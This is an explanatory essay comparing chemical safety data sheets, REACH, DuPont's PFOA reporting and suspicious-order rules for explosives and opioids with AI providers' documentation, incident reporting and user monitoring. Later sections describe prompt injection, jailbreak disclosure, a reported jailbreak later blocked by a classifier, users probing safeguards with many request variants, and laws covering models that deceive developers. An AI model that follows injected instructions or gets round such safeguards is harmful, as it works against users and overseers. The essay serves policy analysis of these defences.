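A safety data sheet has 16 sections in an order set by a UN system for classifying chemicals. The supplier starts with the product's name, recommended uses and hazards, then lists the hazardous ingredients. Later sections cover first aid, firefighting, spills, storage, protective equipment, toxicity and disposal. A firefighter, a company doctor and a new employee all have to find what they need in the same document.

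A safety data sheet mainly describes a chemical's hazards, not how a particular buyer's workers are exposed to them. The same sheet may go to a laboratory that uses a spoonful of solvent and a factory that sprays it all day. The EU tried to address this problem with REACH, its main chemicals law, which took effect in 2007.

### One solvent under REACH

Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes a year of a hazardous substance must assess the uses it supports. For each use, it writes an exposure scenario, which sets out the operating conditions (such as how long a task lasts) and protective measures (such as ventilation or gloves) that keep the risk under control. The supplier puts the relevant scenarios in an annex to the safety data sheet, according to EUR-Lex's *Requirements for the Compilation of Safety Data Sheets*.

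A business that uses the chemical in its own work is a "downstream user". It may use the chemical only under the conditions in the scenario, according to *Extended safety data sheet (eSDS)*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV).

Suppose a workshop buys a solvent to clean metal parts (the numbers here are invented). The supplier's scenario covers wiping by hand for up to four hours a day in a particular type of glove. The supplier calculates that workers can safely breathe air containing up to 100 milligrams of solvent per cubic metre, and estimates that wiping exposes them to 40. Dividing the exposure by the safe level gives 0.4, and a result below 1 means the risk is under control.

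The workshop now wants to spray the parts instead. It can ask the supplier to assess spraying, or find another supplier that already covers it. Otherwise it generally has to go back to wiping or make its own assessment.

Annex XII of REACH sets out the steps for that assessment, and the UK kept them after leaving the EU, in *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020). The workshop first develops an exposure scenario for spraying. If it considers the supplier's hazard assessment appropriate, it can use that instead of repeating any toxicology. It then compares the exposure with the safe level. If spraying produces 250 milligrams per cubic metre, the exposure is 2.5 times the safe level. An extraction booth that removes 90 per cent of the vapour would reduce this to 0.25 times the safe level, so the workshop installs one, records its reasoning and notifies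 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

Some months later, the workshop notices that the solvent softens the recommended gloves within an hour. Article 34 of REACH requires the workshop to tell its supplier, because this casts doubt on the advice in the data sheet. The workshop would also have to report new information about the hazard itself, for example if workers developed asthma. Each distributor passes the information to its own supplier until it reaches the manufacturer. A supplier that learns of a new hazard or a problem with the protective measures must update the sheet without delay and send it to everyone who bought the product in the past 12 months.

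### What EU inspectors found

In 2017, inspectors in 29 countries visited 898 companies to check how these duties worked in practice. According to ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018), only 18 per cent of the companies had broken any of the rules. However, the inspectors mostly checked whether the information was present and consistent, not whether it was correct or useful.

ECHA staff examined 50 of the underlying safety reports and found incorrect exposure estimates, missing scenarios and vague protective measures. Suppliers then passed such errors on to customers. When inspectors compared reports with the scenarios sent to customers, they found that suppliers had copied the scenarios exactly in 63 per cent of cases. Copying made the documents consistent, which partly explains the good inspection results.

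Customers could also have trouble finding the part that applied to them. Most suppliers (77 per cent) sent the same annex to every customer. About a third of annexes contained more than ten scenarios, and a few contained more than 50. Over a third of the annexes with several scenarios had no table of contents. Inspectors found some scenarios available only in English, and others that gave the effect of ventilation as a percentage reduction in exposure, which the customer could not verify.

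User companies almost never fell back on making their own assessment. About 10 per cent of 364 user companies were working outside the conditions in their scenario, but only one had written its own safety report for that reason. Nearly a quarter of user companies had not received a scenario for the substances they used, and 92 per cent of those had not asked why.

Information travelled up the chain unevenly. Of the companies in the middle of the chain, 43 per cent had identified a use that their supplier's documents did not cover, but 70 per cent of these had not told the supplier. Of those that thought the recommended protective measures were wrong or unnecessary, 98 per cent had told the supplier. Under REACH, companies have a right to tell a supplier about an uncovered use but a duty to report doubtful safety measures, which may explain part of the difference. A company may also want to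 keep a new use secret from its competitors. However, only 45 companies had doubted the protective measures, and few would want to admit to an inspector that they had stayed silent.

In ECHA's more general checks of data sheets in 2011 and 2012, inspectors visited 1,181 companies and checked 4,500 sheets, according to its *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*. ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance* reports that 52 per cent of companies had non-compliant sheets. In 2023 inspectors in 28 countries checked more than 2,500 sheets, and 35 per cent failed.

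In a podcast about the 2023 results, ECHA presented the fall from 52 to 35 per cent as progress, although one speaker warned that the projects had checked slightly different things. The figures are also hard to compare because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of sheets. In the earlier project, inspectors checked almost four sheets per company, and a single bad sheet could make a company fail. The share of bad sheets was therefore probably below 52 per cent, and the improvement smaller than it looks.

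Suppliers almost always provide safety data sheets, and in the 2023 project they failed to do so in only about 4 per cent of cases. But 27 per cent of the sheets contained incorrect or implausible information, and 18 per cent lacked a required exposure scenario. Wrong hazard classifications were still common more than 30 years after the EU introduced the sheets.

Penalties may be too rare to change this. Inspectors in the 2017 project mostly gave verbal or written advice. They imposed 28 fines and started no prosecutions.

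### Are the sheets correct, and can workers read them?

*Inconsistent health hazard information across safety data sheets* (Lee, Povey and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems in the sheets for 473 cleaning products used by the health service in England and Wales. Of the 25 ingredients that at least one sheet identified as an airway irritant, only 14 had this warning on every relevant sheet. No sheet gave the warning for three other ingredients that the EU officially classifies as airway irritants.

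Suppliers classify many substances themselves, so some of these differences may reflect honest disagreement. But in some cases the same supplier listed different hazards for the same substance on different sheets. The four ingredients identified as causing respiratory allergies, however, had the right warning every time.

The BlueGreen Alliance, a group of US labour unions and environmental organisations, checked more than 650 safety data sheets and found inaccurate hazard warnings in 30 per cent of them, according to Chemical Processing's *Safety Data Sheets Come Up Short* (2023). The group had chosen chemicals that were especially easy to classify because at least three official bodies agreed on the hazards of each one (BlueGreen Alliance, *The Study*). Among 512 sheets for products containing carcinogens, 15 per cent did not mention cancer in the hazard section, including one for vinyl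 chloride, a well-known human carcinogen.

Comparing a safety data sheet with official lists will not reveal an ingredient that the supplier left out. *The Verification of Hazardous Ingredients Disclosures in Selected Material Safety Data Sheets* describes laboratory tests that found undisclosed hazardous ingredients at concentrations high enough to require disclosure. This does not seem unusual. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008), a review of 24 studies, reports that most of them found sheets that omitted chemicals, sometimes including known carcinogens.

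Even a correct safety data sheet may be too hard for the people who handle the product to understand. Ho and Tenkate (2024), in *Safety Data Sheets as a Hazard Communication Tool*, scored 45 Canadian sheets and rated 39 of them "not suitable" for readers with low literacy. Their scoring method came from patient education and is a slightly unfair test of technical documents, so they adapted it to data sheets. The average score under the adapted method was still "not suitable".

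Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from what a safety data sheet leaves out. Nichols, Scholtz and Horsch (2025), in *Lies of Omission in Safety Data Sheets*, warn that a chemical may be able to explode even if its sheet is accurate and does not mention that hazard. All three work for Dow, which writes many such sheets.

TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, recommends simpler safety data sheets that suit particular groups of readers. Experts in large companies can work with complex documents, but a small employer also needs a short, practical version in plain language. This would help where long annexes go unread, but it would not correct wrong information.

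### Telling the regulator: DuPont and PFOA

US law also requires companies to warn the government about new hazards. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act applies to anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical. If a company obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless it knows that the agency already has the information. The company must report even without proof of harm, so an unpublished test result may be enough to trigger the duty.

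DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon and similar plastics at a plant in West Virginia. The EPA said the company had information about the chemical's risks as early as 1981 but did not report it, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*. The information included blood tests suggesting that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont also had evidence of PFOA in local drinking water. The EPA received key documents in 2001 from a lawyer for residents near the plant, not from DuPont.

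The EPA filed complaints against DuPont in July and December 2004. The EPA reported that the two sides settled on 14 December 2005, and that DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. According to an EPA news release, seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e). DuPont did not admit liability, according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

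This was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but it came 24 years after 1981 and was less than one day of DuPont's sales. In December 2010 DuPont agreed to pay another $3.3 million over 57 violations of the same act, according to Good Jobs First. The EPA again alleged, among other things, that the company had failed to report research indicating a substantial risk. Some of these violations may predate the first settlement, so they do not prove that the first penalty failed to deter DuPont.

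Section 8(e) relies on the company to recognise that a result is serious enough to report, and the EPA may not know the result exists. Other companies besides DuPont had unreported studies. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in the early 1990s, companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and other documents.

### What AI providers tell integrators

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation. The documentation must give integrators a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and help them meet their own legal obligations.

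Annex XII of the AI Act lists the minimum information that model providers must give downstream developers. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, size, design and accepted formats, as well as how to integrate it and information about its training data. The list is closer to a product specification than to a safety data sheet because it omits the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, known ways around the safeguards, and the conditions under which a particular use is safe.

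An integrator might argue that it cannot properly understand a model's limitations without some of this information. It can make that case to providers that have signed the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025. Those providers agree to fill in a standard documentation form and to answer justified requests for further information, normally within 14 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Under a separate chapter, providers of the most capable models send a detailed report on serious risks to the European Commission's AI Office, but integrators have no right to see the full report.

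Integrators can learn more from system cards, the reports that leading providers publish with major models. A system card usually describes tests of the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology, how often the model refuses harmful requests, and how well it resists prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes.

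The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 shows how useful hazard information can be to an integrator. In a computer-use test, the model resisted 71 per cent of prompt injections on its own and 89 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards. An integrator could conclude that it should keep those safeguards on and, because about one attack in nine still succeeded with them, require human approval before the model makes payments.

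But the integrator has to work this out for itself. System cards often run to more than 100 pages and mainly explain why the provider considers the model safe enough to release. The results also come from the provider's test setup, which may have different tools, instructions and users from the integrator's product.

### What an AI exposure scenario would contain

An exposure scenario for AI would describe a particular use and the conditions under which the provider has tested it. For example, the provider of a model used in an assistant for software engineers might supply the following.

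| Part of the scenario | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Use covered | Reviewing and repairing code that the customer owns |
| Operating conditions | A named model version that can read and edit code but cannot reach live systems |
| Protective measures | Keep the provider's filters on, require users to sign in, and have a person approve changes |
| Remaining risk | How often the model still helped with an attack or followed hidden instructions in the provider's tests |
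| Check for the integrator | A set of harmless test requests that the finished product should refuse |
| When to reassess | After further training, a new tool or a new model version |
| Contact | Where to report a problem, and how soon the provider will reply |

Suppose the integrator now wants the assistant to test live servers for weaknesses. This use is outside the scenario, so the integrator would have the same choices as the workshop with its solvent. It could drop the feature, ask the provider to test it, find a provider that already supports it, or make its own assessment.

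A small company would find it difficult to do its own assessment. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that businesses that modify a model may lack the access or information to identify the resulting risks. The provider, however, cannot predict every modification. REACH divides the work sensibly in principle, because the supplier assesses the hazard and the user only has to assess its own exposure. But the inspections suggest that few users would do even that, so the provider should probably cover common uses itself and respond quickly to requests to cover new ones.

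AI also has no equivalent of the safe level in the solvent example. A provider can measure how often a safeguard fails in a test, but there is no agreed failure rate below which the risk is acceptable. One successful prompt injection may waste a few minutes in one product and empty a bank account in another. The provider can at least report the failure rate in the scenario, and the integrator can judge how much harm a failure would do in its own product.

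In other respects, AI providers could do better than chemical suppliers. An integrator can run test requests automatically every time it changes its product, which is much easier than measuring the air in a workshop. The provider can also enforce some of the conditions through the API, for instance by blocking a tool until the integrator has turned on human approval. Since the provider knows which model version and functions each integrator uses, it could send only the scenarios that apply. REACH suppliers who sent the same annex to everyone often lacked this kind of information about their customers.

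### Reporting incidents

The EU and two US states have laws on reporting AI incidents. All three apply mainly to the developers of the most capable models, not to integrators.

| | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the act. Under the code, from 2 days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health |
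| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, when the report goes to a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is even less of a deterrent to a leading AI company than DuPont's penalty was to DuPont.

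These duties mostly start when something has gone wrong. California's duty, for example, covers injuries caused by loss of control over a model and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody has been hurt. Section 8(e) is broader in this respect, because a chemical company must report information about a substantial risk whether or not there has been an incident. An AI provider that discovers a dangerous ability during testing may have to describe it in a risk report before release, but it has no general duty to tell the authorities immediately.

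Information from integrators has an even weaker legal basis. The AI Act has no general duty like Article 34 of REACH, which requires customers to tell their suppliers about new hazards. Providers that follow the code's safety chapter tell integrators and users how to report serious incidents, but integrators can choose not to report to them. Some contracts require reports, as OpenAI's biology programme does for suspected misuse. If AI companies behave like the chemical companies in the 2017 inspections, requiring reports will produce more of them than inviting them, although it may also lead some integrators to avoid looking for problems.

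### Telling the government first: cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI have each discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. They made the discoveries independently, during tests of models they had not yet released. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the two providers said they had promptly informed the US government, before telling the public, and had consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic 2026; also published by OpenAI).

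The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the companies could not repair them by changing their models. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They urged everyone to move to those standards faster and planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

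Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication let other researchers check the work while giving criminals very little help. In the December case, describing the method could have helped attackers until the migration was complete.

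The joint statement gave the public protective advice but not the method for breaking the old standards. Similarly, a chemical data sheet lists the gloves workers should wear without explaining how to use the chemical as a poison. The advice was enough for most organisations, which only need to know which standards to adopt.

However, without the dates, nobody outside the companies and the government can check that the reports were prompt. In the DuPont case, the EPA could show a long delay because it eventually learned when the company had obtained each piece of information. Other countries also depend on the same cryptography, and an intelligence agency that learns of a weakness first could use it for spying while everyone else migrates. The companies could reduce these concerns by giving the dates and technical details to an independent body, which could publish them after the migration.

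Partial disclosure can also cause alarm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their messages (*The world is not ending*, 2026). Johnson took the joint statement as a strong sign that no disaster was imminent (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026). A clear statement with the first warning would probably have prevented some of the confusion.

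### When hazard information helps the misuser

For most chemicals, a warning helps a careful user much more than it helps someone who intends harm. A worker who reads that a gas is toxic can protect themselves, but a poisoner usually knows this already and still has to obtain and release the gas. With AI, a precise description of a hazard can itself be the means of misuse, because someone who reads the exact wording of a jailbreak can try it within seconds.

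How much a provider should disclose depends partly on what the recipient can do with the information. An integrator can act on a warning that its assistant follows instructions hidden in web pages, for example by removing the assistant's ability to send emails. The integrator can do little with a list of questions that make the model give useful advice on growing a virus, because only the provider can retrain the model. The provider should therefore tell integrators about the hidden instructions in some detail, but share details of the virus problem only with the government and a few outside testers.

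The harm from publishing a hazard also depends on whether someone can fix it quickly. Anthropic's new classifier blocks nearly all uses of the June jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, so publishing the technique would do much less harm than before. For the same reason, software researchers often report a flaw privately to the program's maker and publish it after a repair or a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Waiting for a fix works less well for open-weight models, because people can keep using old copies indefinitely.

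Confidentiality agreements help only when few people receive the information. A provider with thousands of integrators cannot expect all of them to keep a jailbreak secret, and some may be resellers or attackers. It could send every integrator a general warning and a required setting, and share the jailbreak itself only with vetted customers who need it to test their own defences.

Providers also have a commercial reason to call embarrassing information dangerous. Failure rates, test conditions and the types of misuse a provider has seen usually give an attacker little help, but they may put off customers. A provider that withholds such information should have to explain its reasons to a regulator that can see the full results. Otherwise an integrator cannot tell whether the provider left information out of a system card for public safety or to protect its sales.

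## Reporting suspicious orders of chemicals and medicines

A supplier that turns away a suspicious buyer protects only itself, because the buyer can try the next supplier. If the supplier also files a suspicious-transaction report, the authorities may be able to find the buyer or connect the order with others that looked harmless separately.

### Explosives ingredients in the EU

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires sellers to report a transaction if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use the chemical to make illegal explosives. It lists five signs: the customer is unclear about the intended use; seems unfamiliar with that use and unable to explain it plausibly; wants an unusual quantity, combination or concentration; refuses to prove their identity, address or business status; or insists on an unusual payment method, such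 as a large amount of cash. Sellers must weigh these signs against everything else they know about the sale.

The reporting duty covers more chemicals than the ban on sales to the public does. Anyone can buy acetone, for example, but a shop must report any suspicious purchase of it, so staff need to know which products the duty covers. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), retailers opposed marking these products on the label because terrorists could also use the marking to learn what to buy. A shop can put the information in the product's barcode instead, so that only the cashier sees it.

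A seller must report a transaction to the national contact point within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, giving its reasons and, if possible, the customer's identity. The contact point must be available day and night. Significant thefts and disappearances must also be reported within 24 hours.

Most contact points are police units, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). The Netherlands has one national telephone number, while Germany lists a separate office for each of its 16 states. A leaflet for shops from the Dutch national counterterrorism coordinator, NCTV (2021), gives the number and recommends keeping high-risk products near or behind the counter. Staff are then more likely to talk to buyers, which matters because several of the warning signs only show up in conversation.

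Sellers of the most tightly controlled chemicals keep the customer's details and stated purpose for 18 months. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* explain that a criminal may make a bomb long after buying the ingredients. *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status* (Hübelbauer, 2026) points out that sellers of finished explosives keep records for ten years. If a bomb-maker stores a chemical for two years, the seller may have deleted the record by the time the police look for it.

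Hübelbauer mainly objects that sellers have to judge a customer on the spot and cannot tell whether the customer's papers are genuine. Nobody will report a buyer who has a plausible trade and a calm manner. He would require business customers to get approval from an authority before they buy. This would catch some prepared liars whom the five signs miss, but a great many farmers and cleaning firms would also have to apply.

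Suspicious purchases are even harder to detect online. In a consultation for the Commission's assessment, 77 per cent of respondents were concerned about online sales, mainly because sellers had difficulty identifying buyers and spotting suspicious purchases. Online marketplaces now have the same reporting duty as shops, but they do not have to monitor everything on their sites. They are also not liable for a suspicious purchase they missed if their detection procedures were reasonable.

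### What is known about the results

Reports of suspicious transactions increased after the EU's first law on explosives ingredients took effect in 2014, according to the European Parliament's summary of a Commission review. Sellers may have become more alert, or more people may have been trying to buy the chemicals. Criminals still looked for countries with looser rules or bought online, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018).

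Since 2022, EU countries have had to send the Commission yearly counts of reports, thefts and inspections. They do not have to say how many reports led to an investigation or an arrest, so the counts cannot show whether the reports were useful. The Commission also withheld details of incidents from its 2018 assessment to avoid exposing weaknesses or harming investigations. The current law required an evaluation by February 2026, which the Commission was still working on in November 2025.

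The clearest case of a report stopping an attack comes from the United States. In February 2011 Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Lubbock, Texas, tried to buy about $435 worth of phenol from Carolina Biological Supply, which mostly serves schools and laboratories. The company reported the order to the FBI. The freight firm due to receive the package for him was also suspicious, so it returned the goods and called the police. Agents found bomb-making materials and a list of possible targets in his flat. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2012.

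Neither company had a legal duty to report the order. Aldawsari had bought other ingredients two months earlier without prompting an investigation. The case shows that a report can be very effective, but also that a bomb-maker may get most of what he needs before anyone notices.

In 2015 a report from a hardware shop near Frankfurt led the police to a pipe bomb, though it is less certain that the report prevented an attack. Staff had alerted the police to a couple who bought an unusual amount of hydrogen peroxide under a false name. The bomb was in the couple's home, and the authorities cancelled a nearby cycling race as a precaution. The husband went to prison for offences that included possessing the bomb, but the court did not find that he had been planning an attack.

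### Drug ingredients and medicines in the United States

US law has separate reporting rules for chemicals used to make illegal drugs and for controlled medicines, such as opioid painkillers. Reports under both sets of rules go to the DEA.

| | Explosives ingredients, EU | Drug ingredients, US | Controlled medicines, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes an order suspicious | The customer's behaviour, an unusual order or unusual payment | An extraordinary quantity, an uncommon way of paying or delivering, or another sign of illegal use | Unusual size, unusual frequency, or a substantial departure from a normal pattern |
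| When to report | Within 24 hours of forming the suspicion | As early as practicable, and before the sale is complete if possible | On discovering the order |
| What happens to the order | The seller may refuse it | The seller needs DEA approval if the agency has already warned it about the buyer | The distributor refuses it, or investigates and ships only if diversion is unlikely |

The three tests for medicines depend on a purchase history, which distributors have because pharmacies order from them repeatedly. A bomb-maker may buy only once, so EU sellers have to rely more on how the customer behaves.

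The tests are only examples, so a distributor must also report an order of normal size if it has another reason for suspicion, such as that most of a pharmacy's customers pay cash for opioids. In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Judge Pillard (2017) called the reporting duty "relatively modest" because the distributor only has to give the agency basic information about certain orders. Investigating an order is optional, and a distributor that reports the order and declines to fill it has nothing more to do.

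### Masters Pharmaceutical

Masters sold medicines in bulk to pharmacies across the United States. In 2008 the DEA accused it of filling suspicious opioid orders from internet pharmacies without reporting them. Masters settled in 2009, paid $500,000 and promised to build a system that would detect such orders.

The system began with a computer program that limited how much of each drug a pharmacy could buy, based on its highest monthly total in the previous six months. If a hypothetical pharmacy's highest total was 10,000 tablets, the program would hold an order that brought its purchases to 11,000 within 30 days. It also held orders that came unusually often or at unusual times.

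This method could detect a sudden increase but not a pharmacy that had always bought too much. Abuse could also raise the limit, because the order for 11,000 tablets could become the pharmacy's new limit if staff released it. The DEA had warned distributors in a 2007 letter that rigid formulas of this kind could miss suspicious orders.

After the program held an order, Masters staff were supposed to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation and verify it independently. They also had to get a list of everything it had dispensed in the latest month and check the pharmacy's file for signs of illegal trade, such as a car park full of out-of-state cars. If anything did not fit, Masters was supposed to report the order and refuse to ship it.

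On hundreds of occasions, staff neither reported a held order nor investigated it properly. They deleted some orders and reduced others until the program no longer held them, then shipped the reduced orders. This may have limited how much oxycodone the pharmacy got from Masters, but it hid from the DEA that the pharmacy had tried to buy more.

When staff did ask questions, they accepted weak answers. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical centre. The file did not include the homes' names or the number of residents. Another pharmacy told Masters that 30 per cent of its prescriptions were for controlled drugs, but its own records showed nearly 70 per cent. A third was paying Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, so it was unclear how it could make a profit legally. Staff often noted that they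 were filling an order "with reservation" but did not report it.

The legal dispute was mostly about when an order becomes suspicious. An administrative judge thought that Masters had to report an order only after deciding that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs, so she found a single violation. The head of the DEA replied that suspicion requires much less evidence than that. He considered any order the program had held to be suspicious until Masters dispelled the suspicion. He revoked the company's registration in 2015, and the appeal court upheld the decision in 2017.

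The DEA's reading makes more sense for a reporting duty. A distributor sees only its own sales to a pharmacy, so it can rarely show that diversion is likely. If it waits for that evidence before reporting, the DEA loses the early warning that reports are supposed to provide.

### The largest distributors

Masters was a fairly small company, but the three distributors that handled most American medicines (McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen) faced similar accusations. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and $150 million in 2017 to settle more such claims. The Justice Department said McKesson had processed over 1.6 million orders for controlled substances in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious, all involving one customer it had recently dropped.

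Cardinal paid $34 million in 2008. In February 2012 the DEA suspended the registration of its warehouse in Lakeland, Florida, with immediate effect. The agency alleged that the warehouse had sold more than 12 million doses of oxycodone to four pharmacies in about four years. Cardinal challenged the suspension in *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder*, but Judge Walton refused to block it. Cardinal later agreed to stop shipping controlled medicines from Lakeland for two years.

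Some distributors had reported large orders, but only in monthly summaries of sales they had already made. In a 2007 letter, the DEA told them that this did not meet their duty to report suspicious orders. A summary can help an investigator build a case, but it arrives after the tablets have reached the pharmacy.

The big companies also set order limits for each customer. In a 2019 lawsuit, New York's attorney general alleged that distributors warned pharmacies when they were close to their limits and helped them adjust the timing and size of orders to stay under the limits. If this is true, the distributors were helping customers avoid detection.

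Rochester Drug Cooperative, a regional distributor in New York State, is the clearest example of how sales incentives could affect reporting. From 2012 to 2016 it received over 1.5 million orders for controlled substances and reported four as suspicious. Over those years its annual oxycodone sales rose from 4.7 million to 42.2 million tablets, and the pay of its chief executive, Laurence Doud, more than doubled. Prosecutors said he had told staff to supply pharmacies that the company's own compliance department considered suspect. In 2019 the company admitted it had intentionally failed to report suspicious orders and agreed to pay $20 million. A jury convicted Doud in 2022, and he was sentenced to 27 months in prison.

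McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen agreed in 2022 to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle opioid claims by states and local governments, without admitting wrongdoing. The distributors mainly argued that they had filled orders from licensed pharmacies for medicines that licensed doctors had prescribed, and that the DEA itself set the limits on how much opioid medicine manufacturers could make. This is a reasonable argument about who caused the opioid crisis, but a weaker excuse for not reporting suspicious orders, because reporting would have cost the companies little and let the DEA decide what to do.

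### Why this matters for chemical suppliers

These distributors sold medicines, and their duty was in some ways easier to meet than a chemical supplier's would be. Every customer had a DEA registration, and the distributors could compare orders over many months. A chemical supplier may know much less about a buyer, and the same solvent can have hundreds of ordinary uses.

Medicine distributors and chemical suppliers have much the same duty. They have to notice a few bad orders among many good ones, then report customers whose business they want to keep. The DEA supervises both medicine distributors and sellers of drug ingredients. If distributors with registered customers and detailed sales data failed to report suspicious orders, chemical suppliers with less information probably need more help and closer supervision.

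### Four causes of the failure

Vague definitions were part of the problem. *Making the Right Call*, by the consultancy Analysis Group, notes that in nearly 50 years the DEA provided little guidance beyond the words of the rule. Hull (2018), one of Masters' lawyers, reports in *DEA Administrative Decisions* that the industry was still complaining about this after the Masters ruling. In the EU, the contact points also wanted a clearer definition of a suspicious transaction. However, vagueness does not explain what happened at Masters, where the company's own program had picked out the orders. And if the rule were very precise, buyers could learn the limit and order just below it.

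The authorities gave suppliers little feedback. The DEA's field offices received reports in different forms, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency's national database of suspicious orders was badly incomplete. European contact points told the Commission that they wanted to exchange more information with businesses. A supplier that never hears what happened to its reports cannot learn which ones were useful, and its staff may conclude that nobody reads them.

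The distributors also had no combined record of what each pharmacy bought. Over two years, distributors shipped nearly nine million hydrocodone tablets to one pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of about 400 people. A pharmacy that buys from several distributors can keep each order fairly small. The DEA could see a pharmacy's total purchases because companies had to report their opioid sales to it, but until 2018 it did not let a distributor check whether a pharmacy was also buying from competitors. This does not excuse a distributor whose own shipments were far too large for the town.

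The fourth cause was a commercial conflict of interest. A distributor could lose a valuable customer by reporting an order, and faced no penalty for staying silent unless the DEA found out. Even then, the penalty was small for a large company. McKesson paid $150 million, less than 0.1 per cent of its yearly revenue. Masters, McKesson and Cardinal all faced new accusations after settling earlier ones, which suggests that the first penalties did not change their conduct enough.

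Enforcement also weakened. The DEA's immediate suspensions, which stop a company's sales before a hearing, fell from 65 in the 2011 fiscal year to nine in 2014. A 2016 law then raised the standard of proof for these suspensions, and Hull notes that critics accused the law of hampering the DEA's power to issue them.

Of the four explanations, commercial conflict best explains the failures at Masters and Rochester, because both companies identified suspicious orders and shipped them anyway. Clearer rules would have made little difference to them. For a distributor trying to comply, the lack of shared data was probably the bigger obstacle, since it could not see what a pharmacy was buying from other suppliers.

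### What makes reporting work better

Reporting suspicious orders seems to work best when the sale is worth little to the seller. Carolina Biological Supply risked losing a $435 order from a stranger, and the freight firm risked even less. An opioid distributor could lose a customer worth millions by reporting one. When a customer is worth that much, someone who does not depend on sales should decide whether to report. The 2022 settlement barred the three distributors' sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders.

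The same settlement created an independent clearinghouse that combines data from the three companies and shows them where the drugs are going. A 2018 law had already required a central DEA database of suspicious orders and given distributors some information about a pharmacy's total purchases. Both changes address the problem in Kermit, although a distributor still has to act on what it sees.

Many American pharmacies record sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine, in a shared electronic log that can immediately block a sale if the customer's purchases across pharmacies would exceed the legal limit. But methamphetamine makers responded by paying groups of people to buy the permitted amount each, so a shared log works only if the recorded identities show who is really obtaining the medicine.

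The US rules on drug ingredients let the DEA give information to suppliers as well as receive it from them. The agency can send a supplier a description of a suspected buyer, and the supplier then needs the agency's approval to complete a sale to that person. This means clerks don't have to rely on intuition, but it only helps with people the agency already suspects.

Draft EU rules would require online marketplaces to check that sellers of drug ingredients have the necessary authorisation before their listings go live. Two European Parliament committees backed the rules by 85 votes to four in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). This duty should require less judgement than reporting suspicious orders, because an authorisation is easier to verify than a buyer's purpose.

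## Monitoring AI use when an integrator stands in between

A medicine distributor sees how much a pharmacy orders but not what happens to the tablets. An AI provider can usually read the request, which may show what the user wants to do. If the request comes through an integrator, though, the provider may not know who the user is.

### How a provider watches its own users

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is the simple case because people use it directly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence.

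OpenAI first scans conversations and account activity with automated systems. Some are classifiers that look for signs of a rule violation, and others are reasoning models. The company also uses hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.

Some misuse shows up only across many messages. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a person trying to get past a safeguard may send hundreds of slight variations of one request. Any one of them might look like an honest question. The individual requests in espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless, so the provider has to compare an account's requests over days or weeks.

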